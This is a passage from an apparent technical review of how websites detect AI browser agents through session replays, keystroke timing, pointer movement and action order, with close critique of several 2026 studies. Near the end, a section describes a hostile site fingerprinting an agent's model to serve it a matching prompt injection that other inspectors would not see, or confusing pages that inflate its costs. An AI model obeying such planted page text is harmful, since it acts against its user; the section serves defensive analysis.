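| rrweb | Password fields |
| Cloudflare | All input fields |
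| Sentry | All input fields and all text |
| Grafana | All input fields and all text, but not page addresses |

The exception in Grafana's recorder matters because the end of a web address can contain a customer number or a search term. Sentry's broader setting protects visitors better but makes a replay harder to follow. Masking doesn't necessarily hurt a detector much, because rrweb writes one asterisk per character, so a masked field still shows the timing of the keystrokes.

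Video has no separate fields to mask, so Kernel's solution is to stop the recording before a sensitive step and start a new one afterwards. This keeps details such as card numbers out of the video, but it also leaves no record of the step where a mistake would do the most harm.

### What operators add

Operators can record things that no website's script can reach. For example, Cloudflare's Browser Run, which rents out browsers, lets customers download a separate list of rrweb events for each tab after a session. They can also download a log of each tab's requests, with their headers, contents, status codes and timing. The log is also available as an *HTTP Archive* (HAR), a standard file format for network traffic.

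The network log fills some of the gaps in the replay. If an agent enters the wrong delivery address, the replay shows only asterisks, but the log may contain the address the browser sent. This helps an auditor but puts the customer at risk, because masking the replay doesn't by itself mask the log. The logged headers may also include the session cookie, which could let somebody else into the account while it is valid.

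AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, offers a fuller record. Besides page changes, user actions and network traffic, AWS's *Session Recording and Replay* lists CDP events and *console logs*, the messages and errors that a page's code writes for developers. The files go into the customer's storage. The viewer lists the pages visited and the time of each action, and clicking an action jumps to that moment. A person can also watch a live session and take control from the agent, so an operator's recordings can contain mixed sessions too.

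AWS's list covers only the browser. Laminar's *Session replay for browser agents* describes a tool that also records the model's side, in a *trace*. A trace divides a run into *spans*, each of which records one piece of work, such as a call to the model or a click, and when it started and ended. Laminar syncs the spans with the browser recording, so moving to a point in one moves the other to the same moment.

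If an agent finished the order in the invented log, the shop would see a gap of almost nine seconds before the last click and could only guess at the reason. The operator's trace might show one span in which the model received the completed form and output a decision to place the order, then a short span for the click. If the agent bought the wrong kettle, the operator could look up what the model had received just before it chose, but the shop could not, because it has only a record of the actions.

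### Putting recordings to use

Most of these products are designed to help developers find out why an agent failed. A log might record only that a click on "Add to cart" had no effect, while the replay shows a cookie notice covering the button. A developer can also use a trace to check whether the model overlooked the notice or the harness clicked in the wrong place.

The other use that AWS and Kernel both advertise is auditing, which means checking what an agent did against what its user asked for or what the agent reported afterwards. Operators have to plan for audits in advance. Cloudflare's recordings are off by default, and a customer can't switch one on after the session has started. They stop after two hours, and Cloudflare deletes them after 30 days, so the recording will be gone if a customer disputes a payment two months later. Datadog also keeps recordings for 30 days, but its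 customers can extend that to 15 months for sessions they select in time.

A website can use its recordings to train a detector, but it needs examples labelled "human" or "agent". Kang, Wang, Fayolle and their colleagues knew the right labels because they had arranged the visits themselves, but an online shop doesn't know which of its visitors were agents. Its staff can watch replays and decide, but they will go by visible signs, such as a pointer that jumps, and will label an agent that moves the pointer smoothly as human. A detector trained on their labels will learn to copy their judgement, including any tendency to mistake keyboard users for agents.

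Labels from outside the recording are safer. The shop can run several agents on its own pages and record them, or use sessions whose requests carry a valid signature. But signed sessions come mostly from cloud agents, so a detector trained only on them may do badly with local ones. Replays are still useful for checking doubtful cases and spotting labels that are plainly wrong.

A shop can also use old sessions to test a new detector without affecting customers. The shop feeds the stored events to the detector in their original order, notes the score after each one, and compares the final decisions with the labels. The detector may use only the events up to that point in the session, or it will do better in the test than it could on a live visit. Fullstory, which sells session replay, has rebuilt a detector from stored sessions.

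The test depends on what data the shop kept. A video doesn't contain the exact time of each key press, and exported logs can lose it too. Fullstory's event format, for example, merges continuous typing into a single change. Old sessions also can't show how visitors would have reacted to the detector. If it would have set a CAPTCHA after ten seconds, the recording doesn't show whether the visitor would have passed it or left for another shop.

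### What a replay cannot show

Datadog offers AI summaries of sessions, which include the user's "intent". The stated intent is a guess based on actions, which can be the same whether someone is buying a kettle as a present or to resell. An operator is better placed to judge intent because it may have the instruction the user typed. But an instruction to buy a kettle doesn't show why the user wants it, and the reasoning a model writes down is not a complete account of why it acted.

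Recordings miss some events. rrweb normally starts recording only after the page finishes loading, so it misses anything an agent does before then. A visitor's browser may also block the script. Browserbase's *Session recording (rrweb)* notes that replays may be unavailable on some sites, such as OpenTable, because the sites block them. These gaps are a particular problem for detection because missing events can look like automation. Before a shop treats a lack of pointer movement as suspicious, it should check that its recorder was working on that page and that the last batch arrived.

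Activity outside the recorded tab is missing as well. Browserbase's old rrweb recordings covered only a session's main tab, which is one reason its videos now cover up to ten tabs. A shop's recorder likewise misses the side panel where a user gives an extension instructions and the other tab where a customer compares prices. The shop's log shows the same kind of gap in events whether a customer is on a rival's site or an agent is waiting for its model to respond.

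## Typing, scrolling and pointer movement as signs of automation

Detection software must first reduce the events in a recorded session to numbers called *features*, such as the average time a key stays down or the distance a visitor scrolls at a time. A classifier then learns from labelled sessions how to use these values to distinguish people from agents.

### From events to features

The two basic features of typing are *hold time*, from the press of a key to its release, and *inter-key time*, from that release to the press of the next key. If someone typing "blue" presses "b" at 0 milliseconds, releases it at 95 and presses "l" at 210, the hold time is 95 milliseconds and the inter-key time is 115. People often press the next key before releasing the last one, which makes the inter-key time negative. Some researchers measure inter-key time from press to press instead, which gives 210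 milliseconds in this example, so inter-key times from different papers may not be comparable.

Scrolling comes in *bursts*, each with a distance and a duration. A trackpad flick might move the page 600 pixels in 400 milliseconds, in many small steps. A single 600-pixel step covers the same distance but has a duration of zero.

For the pointer, the recorder stores a series of positions before each click. A simple way to describe the path is its *movement efficiency*:

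$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\text{straight-line distance from start to end}}{\text{length of the path travelled}}$$

If the pointer starts 605 pixels from the "Add to cart" button and travels 700 pixels to reach it, the efficiency is 0.86. A straight path scores 1. Other features describe how much the path bends, such as the angle formed by three successive positions. Angles are convenient because they don't depend on the visitor's screen resolution.

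*Click duration* is the time between pressing and releasing the mouse button. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab et al., 2026) reports that human clicks typically last 100–120 milliseconds and vary by about 30, while automated clicks last less than 10 and hardly vary.

A detector normally uses both the average and the spread of each measurement over the session. A program can wait 100 milliseconds after every key, but a person who averages 100 will wait, say, 60 after one key and 180 after another.

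Some features cannot be measured in every session. A visitor who pastes an address has no inter-key times for it, and one who never scrolls has no scroll distance. Wang and colleagues enter −1 in these cases, while Choudhary and colleagues add a separate yes-or-no column. Both methods let the classifier treat the absence of typing or scrolling as evidence, and such absences mattered a good deal in both studies.

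### Why software produces unusual values

A person has to move the pointer across the screen to click a button, and the mouse sends a series of positions along the way. An agent's harness usually passes a command such as "click this button" to an automation library, which finds the button and tells the browser to register a click there, so there is no pointer path across the screen to record.

Libraries use similar shortcuts to enter text. They can fill a field with a whole address in one step, paste it, or send key presses one at a time with a delay the programmer chose. To scroll, they can make the browser jump straight to an element. These shortcuts make sense for a developer who wants to fill in a form quickly, and most pages work just as well with them.

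Every browser event has an isTrusted property, which is false if a script on the page created the event. But Choudhary and colleagues point out that automation libraries work through the browser's own control interface, so their clicks and key presses count as trusted, like a person's. A shop therefore has to look at the pattern of events to detect them.

The keystroke timings recorded on a web page can differ from those set in the agent's code. Browser Use's code holds each key down for 1 millisecond and leaves 18 milliseconds before the next, but Wang and colleagues recorded averages of about 10 milliseconds for the hold and 5 for the gap. They suspect that the browser was busy redrawing the page and handled the queued events in bunches. If so, the same agent could show different timings on a slower computer or a page that takes longer to draw.

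### Seven agents and 56 students

Wang and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of people and agents so far. They built a website with three tasks. In the first, visitors booked a flight through a form with date pickers and drop-down menus. In the second, they searched for keyboards under $50 and put three in a cart. In the third, they read a forum thread and posted a summary of it.

The researchers divided each agent's 1,000 visits among these tasks. The 56 students were to do each task three times on their own computers, which would make 504 visits. The paper reports 546 and doesn't explain the difference. Each agent visit had its own random web address, so the researchers knew which agent had made it. The same kind of script recorded both agents and students.

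The researchers computed 418 browser features and 50 behavioural features from each visit. They trained XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, to identify the agent or label the visitor as human. The behavioural features alone gave an F1 score of 0.999, compared with 0.82 for the browser features alone and a perfect score for the two combined.

The typing data show why behaviour worked so well:

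| Visitor | Way of entering text | Mean inter-key time (ms) | Mean hold time (ms) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students | Keys | 120.4 | 97.5 |
| Manus | Keys | 1.4 | 52.9 |
| Browser Use | Keys | 5.3 | 10.2 |
| Skyvern | Keys, but only for the last 20 characters | 9.5 | 11.3 |
| Claude for Chrome | Sets the field's contents directly; keys if told to type | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| ChatGPT Agent | Pastes with Ctrl+V | none | 66.6 |
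| Comet | Pastes | none | 3.0 (Windows only) |
| Atlas | Pastes | none | none |

The students typed about 55 words a minute, an ordinary speed. Manus, the slowest agent that typed with keys, typed about 220. For each agent that typed, the students' inter-key times were longer in practically every pairing of a student session with an agent session. The students' timing also varied far more.

Some agents entered text in stranger ways. Skyvern enters all but the last 20 characters of a long text in one step and then types the rest. A 30-character street address would appear as ten characters at once, followed by 20 key presses about 10 milliseconds apart. ChatGPT Agent pasted with Ctrl+V even when its browser was identified as running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. In the forum task, agents were told to type their reply instead of pasting it, but only Claude changed its method.

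Corrections are weak evidence that a customer is human, because both agents also delete text. Deletions made up 7% of Manus's key presses and 2% of Skyvern's, and the students' rate was similar. Manus pressed delete before it started typing in a field, perhaps to clear it. Skyvern sometimes typed a text, deleted all of it and typed another version.

All seven agents clicked without moving the pointer across the page. Each click produced a single pointer event at the spot of the click, while the students produced a continuous stream of events. The agents differed more in how they scrolled. Skyvern and Manus tended to jump straight to an element, and several others moved down the page in short steps. ChatGPT Agent scrolled farther and for longer than the average student, so a rule that flagged short scrolls would miss it.

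However, the agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in Kang and colleagues' experiment did move the pointer from one click to the next, and they entered text one character at a time. These agents worked from screenshots. The version of Claude that Kang and colleagues tested was the computer-use tool for developers, not the Chrome extension that Wang and colleagues tested. A shop that looked only for missing pointer movement would catch the extension but might miss the developer tool. The classifier still separated all six agents from people using behaviour alone, because it also used other features.

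### Were the test users new to the classifier?

A detector has to work on people it has never encountered, and Wang and colleagues probably did not test this. They set aside a fifth of the data for testing but don't mention keeping each student's sessions together. Each student had nine or ten sessions, so if the split was random, almost every student in the test data would also have several sessions in the training data. The classifier may therefore have learned how these particular students type.

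The problem is worse for the browser features, because the students used their own computers. Their sessions produced 57 different browser fingerprints, none of which matched an agent's. A classifier could classify many human sessions correctly by recognising computers from the training data. Wang and colleagues warn that people and agents may share fingerprints in practice.

This probably matters little for typing, since a new student is very unlikely to type with gaps of 5 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues have published their data, so another team could repeat the test with some students left out of training entirely.

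Kang and colleagues' test comes closer to this. Thirty people each visited the site, and in each round the researchers trained the classifier on 29 sessions of each kind and tested it on the ones left out. If each person contributed one session, as the description suggests, nobody was in both the training and test sets. Using the behavioural features, the classifier made no errors. But with only 30 people, the actual false positive rate could still be nearly 10%, at the 95% confidence level. Everyone also used the researchers' laptop, so the data contain little variety in mice, trackpads and keyboards.

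Both groups of people were also doing set tasks. A real customer may paste an address from an email. The most important behavioural feature in Wang and colleagues' combined classifier was whether the session contained a paste event. This feature also helps to tell the agents apart, so its ranking doesn't show how the classifier would label a person who pastes. A shop would need to test the classifier on sessions where people paste before relying on it.

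### An unfamiliar task

Wang and colleagues also trained the classifier on two of their tasks and tested it on the third. The F1 scores fell, sometimes sharply:

| Task left out of training | Behaviour alone | Behaviour and browser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forum | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Shopping | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Flight booking | 0.63 | 0.97 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to the different actions each task requires. Claude set field contents directly when it booked flights and shopped, but it typed with keys on the forum because the instructions asked it to. A classifier trained without the forum task therefore had no examples of Claude typing. The flight form has many fields and menus, so leaving it out removes much of the evidence about how each agent fills in a form.

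The good scores in the last column may depend heavily on the test computers. The browser stays the same when the task changes, so a classifier that has learned the browser fingerprints of the researchers' machines, the cloud agents and the students' laptops can use them again. These features would help a shop less when new customers arrived with new devices.

However, the low F1 scores may mostly come from mistaking one agent for another, not from flagging people as agents. The paper doesn't give separate results for people on the unfamiliar tasks, though a shop would want those results first.

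A shop can avoid part of the problem by training a detector on its own search page and checkout. This is harder for a company that sells one detector to thousands of websites, because forms on different sites may require quite different actions.

### How long the detector has to watch

A shop may want to act before the visitor places an order, so Wang and colleagues tested their classifier on the first 5 seconds of behaviour, then 10, and so on up to 3 minutes. The scores levelled off after about 3 minutes with behaviour alone and after about 1 minute with browser features added.

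Most agents finished their tasks within 3 minutes, so a detector that used only behaviour would perform best at about the time the visit ended. The shop could still use the result to decide whether to review an order before dispatch, but it would often come too late to change what the visitor sees.

Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured visits in requests instead of seconds. Handshake and header features were more accurate at the start, when visitors had done little on the page, but the accuracy of behavioural features improved faster as events accumulated. A shop could start with the network evidence and give behaviour more weight as the visit goes on.

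### The comparison with Cloudflare

Wang and colleagues repeated the tasks with two of Cloudflare's free controls switched on. AI Crawl Control lets a website block particular AI bots, and Block AI Bots is a single switch for blocking AI crawlers. Only Manus failed to complete the tasks. Since Cloudflare lists Manus as a verified bot, the researchers think Cloudflare blocked it because it identified itself.

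Cloudflare also blocked some requests connected with three of the other agents. For Claude and Comet, the blocked requests came from the companies' own servers, while the agents kept working in the local browser. ChatGPT Agent also finished its tasks, even though some requests under the name ChatGPT-User failed. A website owner looking only at Cloudflare's list of blocked requests might wrongly conclude that Cloudflare had stopped all three agents.

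Wang and colleagues contrast this with their own classifier, which detected all seven agents. The comparison favors their classifier because they had trained it on visits by the same agents to the same website, while Cloudflare's controls had no such training and mainly target bots that Cloudflare already knows. The result shows that blocking known AI bots does little against agents that don't identify themselves. Fayolle and colleagues found much the same with a similar combination of free settings. Neither test covered Cloudflare's paid bot management.

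### Should agents have their own category?

Many detectors have only two labels, "human" and "bot". Choudhary and colleagues tested how such a detector classifies AI agents. They recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome through Playwright, a widely used automation library. The ten tasks included filling in forms, logging in, reading Wikipedia pages and dragging objects. The human data came from a public collection of CAPTCHA-solving sessions.

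The researchers simulated the bots by drawing values for each feature from statistical distributions and did not record any real bot traffic. Some bots produced no pointer, keyboard or scroll events, some moved in a crude and regular way, and others had values that overlapped with those of people.

They trained four detectors on people and bots only, then gave them the agent sessions:

| Detector | Agents labelled human |
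| --- | --- |
| Simple neural network | 39.1% |
| SAINT, a neural network designed for tables of data | 34.5% |
| Random forest, a large set of decision trees | 30.0% |
| XGBoost | 0% |

When the researchers added "agent" as a third label and trained on examples of all three groups, the errors disappeared. Across three types of classifier and ten random splits of the data, every run identified all the agents in the test data and labelled no other session an agent. Each run tested only about 154 agent sessions, so the true detection rate could be as low as 97.6%.

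The first detectors failed because their training data had no examples of agents. Choudhary and colleagues go too far in concluding that the weakness is built into two-label detectors. According to a footnote in their paper, a two-label detector would have learned to catch agents if its training data had included agents labelled as bots. XGBoost also had only two labels, and it caught every agent.

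The better argument for a third label is that a shop may want to treat agents differently from other bots. It might let an agent buy a kettle and ask it to sign its requests, but block a bot that is testing stolen passwords. With only two labels, the shop has to apply the same policy to the agent and the bot.

The 39.1% figure depends on the simulated bots, although the paper describes it as independent of them because the human and agent sessions were real. The detectors learned to recognize bots from the simulation, so with different simulated bots they would have classified a different share of agents as human.

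### The automation interface leaves the traces

Choudhary and colleagues expected agents to be recognizable because they pause to wait for the model between runs of quick actions. The researchers designed four features to capture this pattern: how much the gaps between actions varied, the share of long gaps, the share of short gaps, and the delay before the first action.

To find out which features the detector needed, the researchers started with all 17 behavioural features and removed them one at a time, making sure the remaining set still caught every agent. All four features of the pause pattern were gone after ten steps. Only the rate of pointer events and the variation in click duration remained. Both depend on how Playwright sends input to the browser. It produces few pointer events, and its clicks all last about the same time.

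This shows only that the detector could do without the pauses, which may still contain information. But other evidence also suggests that the software around the model affects how an agent types. Skyvern's code sets a delay of 10 milliseconds between keys, and Wang and colleagues measured 9.5. When Kang and colleagues gave three agents the same model, Skyvern and AutoGen filled in the fields with almost no key presses while Browser Use made many, a difference the model can't explain.

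The model determines what an agent clicks and when it scrolls. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) uses such actions to identify the model behind an agent. However, the harness and its library normally set how long a click lasts.

This is a problem for the three-label approach, because an ordinary Playwright script with no language model would send its clicks the same way the agents did. A detector that relies on traces of Playwright might well label that script "agent". Choudhary and colleagues' experiment can't rule this out, because none of their bots ran in a browser. A shop that treated agents better than bots could end up giving bots the better treatment too.

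The paper calls XGBoost's success with two labels brittle because XGBoost relied on missing scroll and pointer events, which the researchers regard as a coincidence. But it later names much the same absences as the main reason the three-label detector works. It is hard to see why they would be a coincidence in one detector and a sound basis for the other.

The search for a minimal set of features showed that the share of agents caught can be misleading on its own. A classifier using only the straightness of the pointer's path caught 100% of agents, but only because it labelled every session "agent", including those of people and bots. Its precision was 33% because a third of the sessions came from agents. Classifiers using the best pairs of features caught every agent with a precision of at least 99%, but they still confused some people with bots. Separating all three groups well required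 five features.

The researchers also tested agents that disguised their behaviour. Detection still worked in all of these tests, but the researchers only tested input sent to the browser through Playwright.

### When the human data come from CAPTCHAs

In this dataset, people solved CAPTCHAs by moving a mouse and clicking. They never typed, scrolled or went to another page, while Claude's tasks involved all three. A classifier could score perfectly on this data by learning that anyone who types is an agent, but it would be useless to a shop, where every customer has to type an address.

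Choudhary and colleagues recognised the problem and ran an *ablation*, a test that removes part of a system to see whether it matters. They removed every feature connected with typing, scrolling or the gaps between actions, which left nine measurements of pointer movement, clicks and event timing. All nine make sense for both a CAPTCHA and a web form. The detector still identified every agent, but it became slightly worse at telling people from bots.

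This is a good answer to the worry about typing, but it doesn't address a difference in how the data were collected. The researchers reconstructed the clicks in the CAPTCHA dataset from stored readings of the pointer's position and the mouse button's state, whereas for Claude they recorded the browser's own events. A change of recorder can alter the number of pointer events per second and the measured length of a click, the two features that survived the elimination. Part of the perfect score may therefore come from differences between the recorders.

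The tests with disguised agents don't settle this, because those sessions also ran through Playwright rather than the CAPTCHA recorder. The obvious remedy is to have people do the same ten tasks as Claude with the same recorder running. Choudhary and colleagues recommend collecting human data on matching tasks.

Wang and colleagues' study already has that design, with people and agents doing the same tasks on the same kind of page. It found the same lack of pointer movement before clicks, so the effect of the automation interface is probably real. But the two studies recorded it slightly differently. Wang and colleagues' agents produced one pointer event at each click, which looks like a sudden jump across the page. Choudhary and colleagues counted such jumps before clicks and found none in any of the 1,025 agent sessions, while people and simulated bots had some. A jump therefore suggests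 an agent in Wang and colleagues' data but a person or simulated bot in Choudhary and colleagues' data. A shop that copied a rule from either paper without checking it against its own recorder could flag the wrong visitors.

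## Timing and order of actions as marks of a particular agent

Agents that run in the same harness click and type in much the same way, because the harness produces their clicks and key presses. They can still differ in how long they wait before each action and in which action they choose. A website could use these differences to identify the model behind an agent, or to help decide whether a visitor is an agent.

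### A visit as actions and gaps

To study timing, researchers reduce a session to a list of actions and the time between them. If $u_t$ is the action at step $t$ and $\Delta_t$ is the gap before the next one, a session of $T$ actions is

$$u_1, \Delta_1, u_2, \Delta_2, \ldots, \Delta_{T-1}, u_T.$$

Suppose an agent opens a shop's home page and clicks the search box after 5.2 seconds. It submits the search at 8.1 seconds, opens a kettle's page at 12.4, scrolls at 16.0 and clicks "Add to cart" at 20.1. The gaps between actions are 2.9, 4.3, 3.6 and 4.1 seconds, averaging 3.7 with a standard deviation of about 0.6. A classifier can use those numbers, the delay before the first click and the order of the actions to help identify the agent.

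Each gap between actions includes the time it takes the browser to carry out an action, the harness to collect a new screenshot or copy of the DOM, and the model to reply. The browser's share can be large. *MyAG* (2026), a framework for building and measuring agent systems, includes timings from a web agent that used Playwright. Excluding the model's time, a click took 3.66 seconds on average, typing 2.55 and a scroll 1.00. An agent that scrolls a lot will therefore have shorter gaps than one that mostly clicks, even if both use the same model.

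The harness also controls how often the model is called. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, AutoGen had the longest gaps between events, which the researchers attributed to its calling the model for every action. Harnesses that get several actions from one call produce a mix of short and long gaps.

Choudhary and colleagues' detector didn't need these timing gaps to separate agents from people, because the automation software left clearer traces. When every visitor is an agent in the same harness, those traces are the same for all of them, so timing matters much more.

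### Fourteen models in one harness

Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues tested this case in *Known By Their Actions*. They ran 14 models in Midscene.js, a harness that shows the model only screenshots and acts through Playwright. Each model attempted each of 1,050 tasks once. The tasks came from four collections, which the paper calls environments, but covered only two websites. The agents answered questions on Wikipedia and chose products on Amazon.

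A script recorded clicks, key presses, scrolls, page changes and when a text field became active. It did not record pointer movement. The researchers computed 41 features from each session, including:

- the average gap between clicks and how much it varied
- the time before the first action
- the average gap in the second half of the session divided by that in the first half, which rises if an agent slows down as its history grows
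- the share of clicks that landed on links
- how often the agent reversed direction while scrolling
- the share of page changes made with the back button

Each task collection had its own XGBoost classifier, trained on half of the collection's tasks and tested on about a quarter. Random guessing among the 14 models would be right about 7% of the time.

| Task collection | Website | Average F1 over 14 models |
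| --- | --- | --- |
| 2WikiMultiHop | Wikipedia | 0.79 |
| FRAMES | Wikipedia | 0.75 |
| WebShop | Amazon | 0.74 |
| DeepShop | Amazon | 0.73 |

The paper's headline figure, "up to 96% F1", is the score for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one collection. The introduction wrongly presents it as an average over all 14. The full results include a higher score, 97% for Qwen3.5-27B on FRAMES, and scores as low as 45%, for GLM-4.6V-Flash on WebShop. The averages are a better guide to what a website could expect, but they depend on the number of candidate models. With only two to choose between, the classifier scored about 0.97.

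Timing contributed most to the classifier's decisions, especially how much the gaps varied, the average gap between clicks and the delay before the first action. Nine of the models ran on the researchers' own server and five ran on commercial services, so timing depended on the hardware and the connection as well as the model. Moving a model to faster chips could therefore change its fingerprint even if the model itself stayed the same.

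Lugoloobi and colleagues checked part of this by running three of the models under two serving programs. A classifier trained on one program and tested on the other scored 0.83–0.84, and 0.70–0.73 without timing features. Guessing among three models would score about 0.33, so the choice of actions also helps identify the model. They did not vary the hardware or its location.

Adding random delays between actions made the original classifier perform much worse. A classifier retrained on delayed sessions recovered most of the lost performance by relying more on what the agents did, such as where they clicked and how often they pressed keys like Enter.

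Across all 14 models, the correlation between capability and ease of identification was close to zero, though with so few models a moderate correlation could easily go undetected. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% of the FRAMES questions correctly and UI-TARS-1.5-7B under 3%, but UI-TARS was easier to recognise.

### Another harness, another task

The fingerprint is specific to a model running in a particular harness. The researchers ran six of the models again in Browser Use, which gives the model the page's HTML text as well as screenshots. Random guessing among the six models would score about 0.17.

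| Training data | Tested on Midscene.js | Tested on Browser Use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2WikiMultiHop, Midscene.js | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| 2WikiMultiHop, Browser Use | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 2WikiMultiHop, both | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| WebShop, Midscene.js | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| WebShop, Browser Use | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| WebShop, both | 0.81 | 0.74 |

A classifier trained on one harness was useless on the other, but one trained on both scored 0.74–0.81. The website therefore needs examples of each combination of model and harness. It can collect these for a few popular products, but not for every developer who connects a model to their own harness.

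The classifier also performed worse when the task changed. When it was trained on one set of Wikipedia questions and tested on the other, its average F1 fell to 0.41 or 0.50, depending on the direction. Training on both sets brought it back to about 0.8. Training on Wikipedia and testing on Amazon, or the reverse, gave an F1 below 0.30. A shop would need to train the classifier on agents doing a variety of tasks on its own pages.

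One result suggests that the classifier sometimes learned the conditions of the experiment. It recognised Qwen3.5-27B almost perfectly within each set of Wikipedia questions, but scored below 2%, far worse than guessing, when trained on one set and tested on the other. That model's sessions must have differed between the sets, perhaps because the questions called for a different approach or the server was running at a different speed.

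### An agent the classifier has never met

So far, the classifier had examples of every model it might encounter, which is called *closed-set* identification. In *open-set* identification, some visitors belong to no known category, and the classifier has to detect them. Websites face the open-set problem whenever a company releases a new model. Kang and colleagues' study, from the same year, already used Claude, Gemini and GPT models outside these 14.

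To test this, Lugoloobi and colleagues left out one model at a time, trained the classifier on the other 13, and then mixed sessions from the missing model with new sessions from the known ones. They measured success with the *AUROC*, here the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen session from the unknown model as more unfamiliar than one from a known model. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

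Most models scored above 0.60, which is only a little better than guessing. At 0.60, the classifier ranks the known session as the more unfamiliar in two out of five pairs. GPT-5.4 scored highest, with 0.84 on one set of Wikipedia questions. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify on that set when the classifier had been trained on it, but here it scored 0.47, 0.38 and 0.46 on three of the four collections. Those scores are below chance, so the paper's statement that detection is "consistently above chance" doesn't hold for every model.

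Seed's results seem contradictory because the two tests measure different things. When the classifier has examples of Seed, it can learn a small, reliable difference between Seed and its nearest neighbour. Without those examples, it doesn't learn to use that difference and confidently assigns Seed's sessions to the neighbour.

A shop may not need to identify an unfamiliar model, as long as its detector doesn't mistake the agent for a human customer. This experiment can't show whether a detector would make that mistake, because it included no people. Wang and colleagues had human data but built their classifier for a fixed list of agents, and Kang and colleagues also tested only agents they had trained on. The closest evidence comes from Choudhary and colleagues' two-label detectors, which were trained without agent data and classified between 0% and 39% of agents as human. A straightforward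 way to get better evidence would be to train a detector on Wang and colleagues' published data with one agent left out, then test it on that agent.

### How a hostile site could use a fingerprint

Lugoloobi and colleagues regard their method mainly as a threat to the people who use agents. A web page can contain a *prompt injection*, text written so that an agent mistakes it for its user's instructions. Different injections work on different models. An attacker who has identified the model behind an agent can choose an injection known to work on it, rather than trying generic attacks or experimenting, both of which risk failure or discovery.

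The site could also show the attack only to that model. A security researcher who inspected the page with another model, or in an ordinary browser, would see nothing wrong. The researchers describe a second use, in which the site serves confusing pages to an expensive model so that it reasons at length and the user pays for the extra computation. A site might also block a competitor's model.

The agent gets no warning, because the site records only what any page can record. The method also takes little time or money. Collecting all the sessions took about three days and $2,890 in fees for the commercial models, and retraining the classifier took about three seconds.

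The researchers did not carry out any of these attacks. The method also has a practical weakness in that it needs a long visit. Averaged over the four collections, F1 was 0.27 after 10 events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100, close to the 0.75 for whole sessions. Each key press counts as an event, so a visitor who types a full address produces events faster, but an agent that reads one page and leaves would give the site little data for identifying it.

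Identifying the model from its actions is most useful when the harness accepts models from many companies, as Browser Use does. The operator of a hostile site may not need to do this for commercial agents. If the operator can recognise Claude for Chrome from the way the extension fills in a form, the model must be some version of Claude.

### Six agents, 30 people and three crawlers

Kang and colleagues tried to identify the whole agent, whatever model and harness it uses. Their site had seven pages. Three were versions of an email form, one with a submit button that did nothing. The others had a panel to scroll, a button that appeared only when the pointer was over it, a quiz, and a button that responded after a delay of 1.5 to 3 seconds. Six agents and three crawlers made 30 visits each, and 30 people took part.

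According to the paper's introduction, "the combination of four features" identifies agents with 100% accuracy. Each of the four is a group of measurements, covering request timing, the TLS handshake, HTTP headers and behaviour on the page, and there are almost 190 measurements in total. Behaviour alone also scored 100%, so the combined result doesn't show that the other groups are necessary.

The published averages aren't quite comparable because only some include the crawlers. Crawlers don't run the page's scripts, so they have no behavioural data. They are also very easy to recognise from their network traffic, which raises the averages for the other three groups. The last column below averages the paper's scores for the six agents and the humans only.

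| Features | Published F1 | Agents and humans only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing of requests | 0.852 | 0.793 |
| TLS handshake | 0.744 | 0.635 |
| HTTP headers | 0.790 | 0.699 |
| Behaviour on the page | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| All four | 1.000 | 1.000 |

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were easy to recognise by request timing, with F1 scores of 0.90 or more. Claude was fast and steady from one visit to the next, while Gemini was slow but even. ChatGPT's gaps between requests varied the most, and seven of its 30 visits lasted around 700 seconds. People were the hardest to recognise by timing, with an F1 score of 0.54, which matters for a shop because they are the visitors it most wants to avoid misjudging.

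The perfect behavioural score rests on 30 sessions for each agent, so the classifier could still miss nearly 10% of any one agent's visits and wrongly flag nearly 10% of people. The site may also have made classification easier than it would be elsewhere. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the page with the delayed button in every visit. The researchers suggest that these agents list the pages before they start and that the last one gets lost. The features include which pages the visitor opened, so the classifier could separate these four from AutoGen, Browser Use and the people by the skipped page alone. Only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the button that appeared under the pointer.

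These differences in the order and choice of actions are real, but they depend on seven unusual pages and one prompt. They might disappear on a shop's checkout, where the address form is mandatory.

The researchers also measured how quickly the classifier could decide. With all four groups of features, its average F1 exceeded 0.60 after three requests. Request timing alone stayed near 0.30 early in the visit, because two or three gaps are a poor measure of a visitor's usual pace. Headers were useful from the first request because every request has them. Some handshake features took longer because they appear only when the browser has several requests in progress.

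Three requests may be only a page, its style sheet and one image, so the early score comes mostly from the network rather than the visitor's actions. Some of it may also come from the laptop that all the human visitors shared. When the researchers removed features that could reveal the machine or connection, the handshake score for humans fell from 0.97 to 0.84. Kang and colleagues suggest putting a harmless page in front of protected content to give the classifier time. An F1 of 0.60 would justify watching a visitor more closely but is much too low to justify blocking one.

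### Does Skyvern move the pointer?

Kang and colleagues report in their text that Skyvern moved the pointer less than any other agent, but in the caption of a chart that plots key presses against pointer movement, they single it out as "human-like". Wang and colleagues found that none of their seven agents, including Skyvern, moved the pointer continuously.

The measurements may not conflict. Kang and colleagues added up the distance the pointer travelled. That total is the same whether the pointer jumps 150 pixels in a single event or glides 150 pixels through 20 positions, so a positive distance doesn't prove continuous movement. The caption probably refers to the balance between mouse and keyboard use. Skyvern pressed almost no keys because it put text directly into the fields, so any pointer activity stood out. This doesn't much resemble a person, who would have typed the email address.

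The same caution applies to Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, whose total pointer distance on the email form was more than 150 pixels. That total can't establish that the pointers actually moved from one click to the next, as Kang and colleagues say they did. Counting the pointer positions before each click would settle the question for all four agents.

### Akamai's model of mouse events

Laboratory studies choose their features by hand. In a two-part study of behavioural telemetry, the data that a page's script sends back about a visitor's actions, Akamai researchers instead trained a *transformer*, the type of neural network behind language models, to find patterns in mouse events itself. They compare these events to words, because the rhythm and frequency of many words can reveal much more about a writer than one word can.

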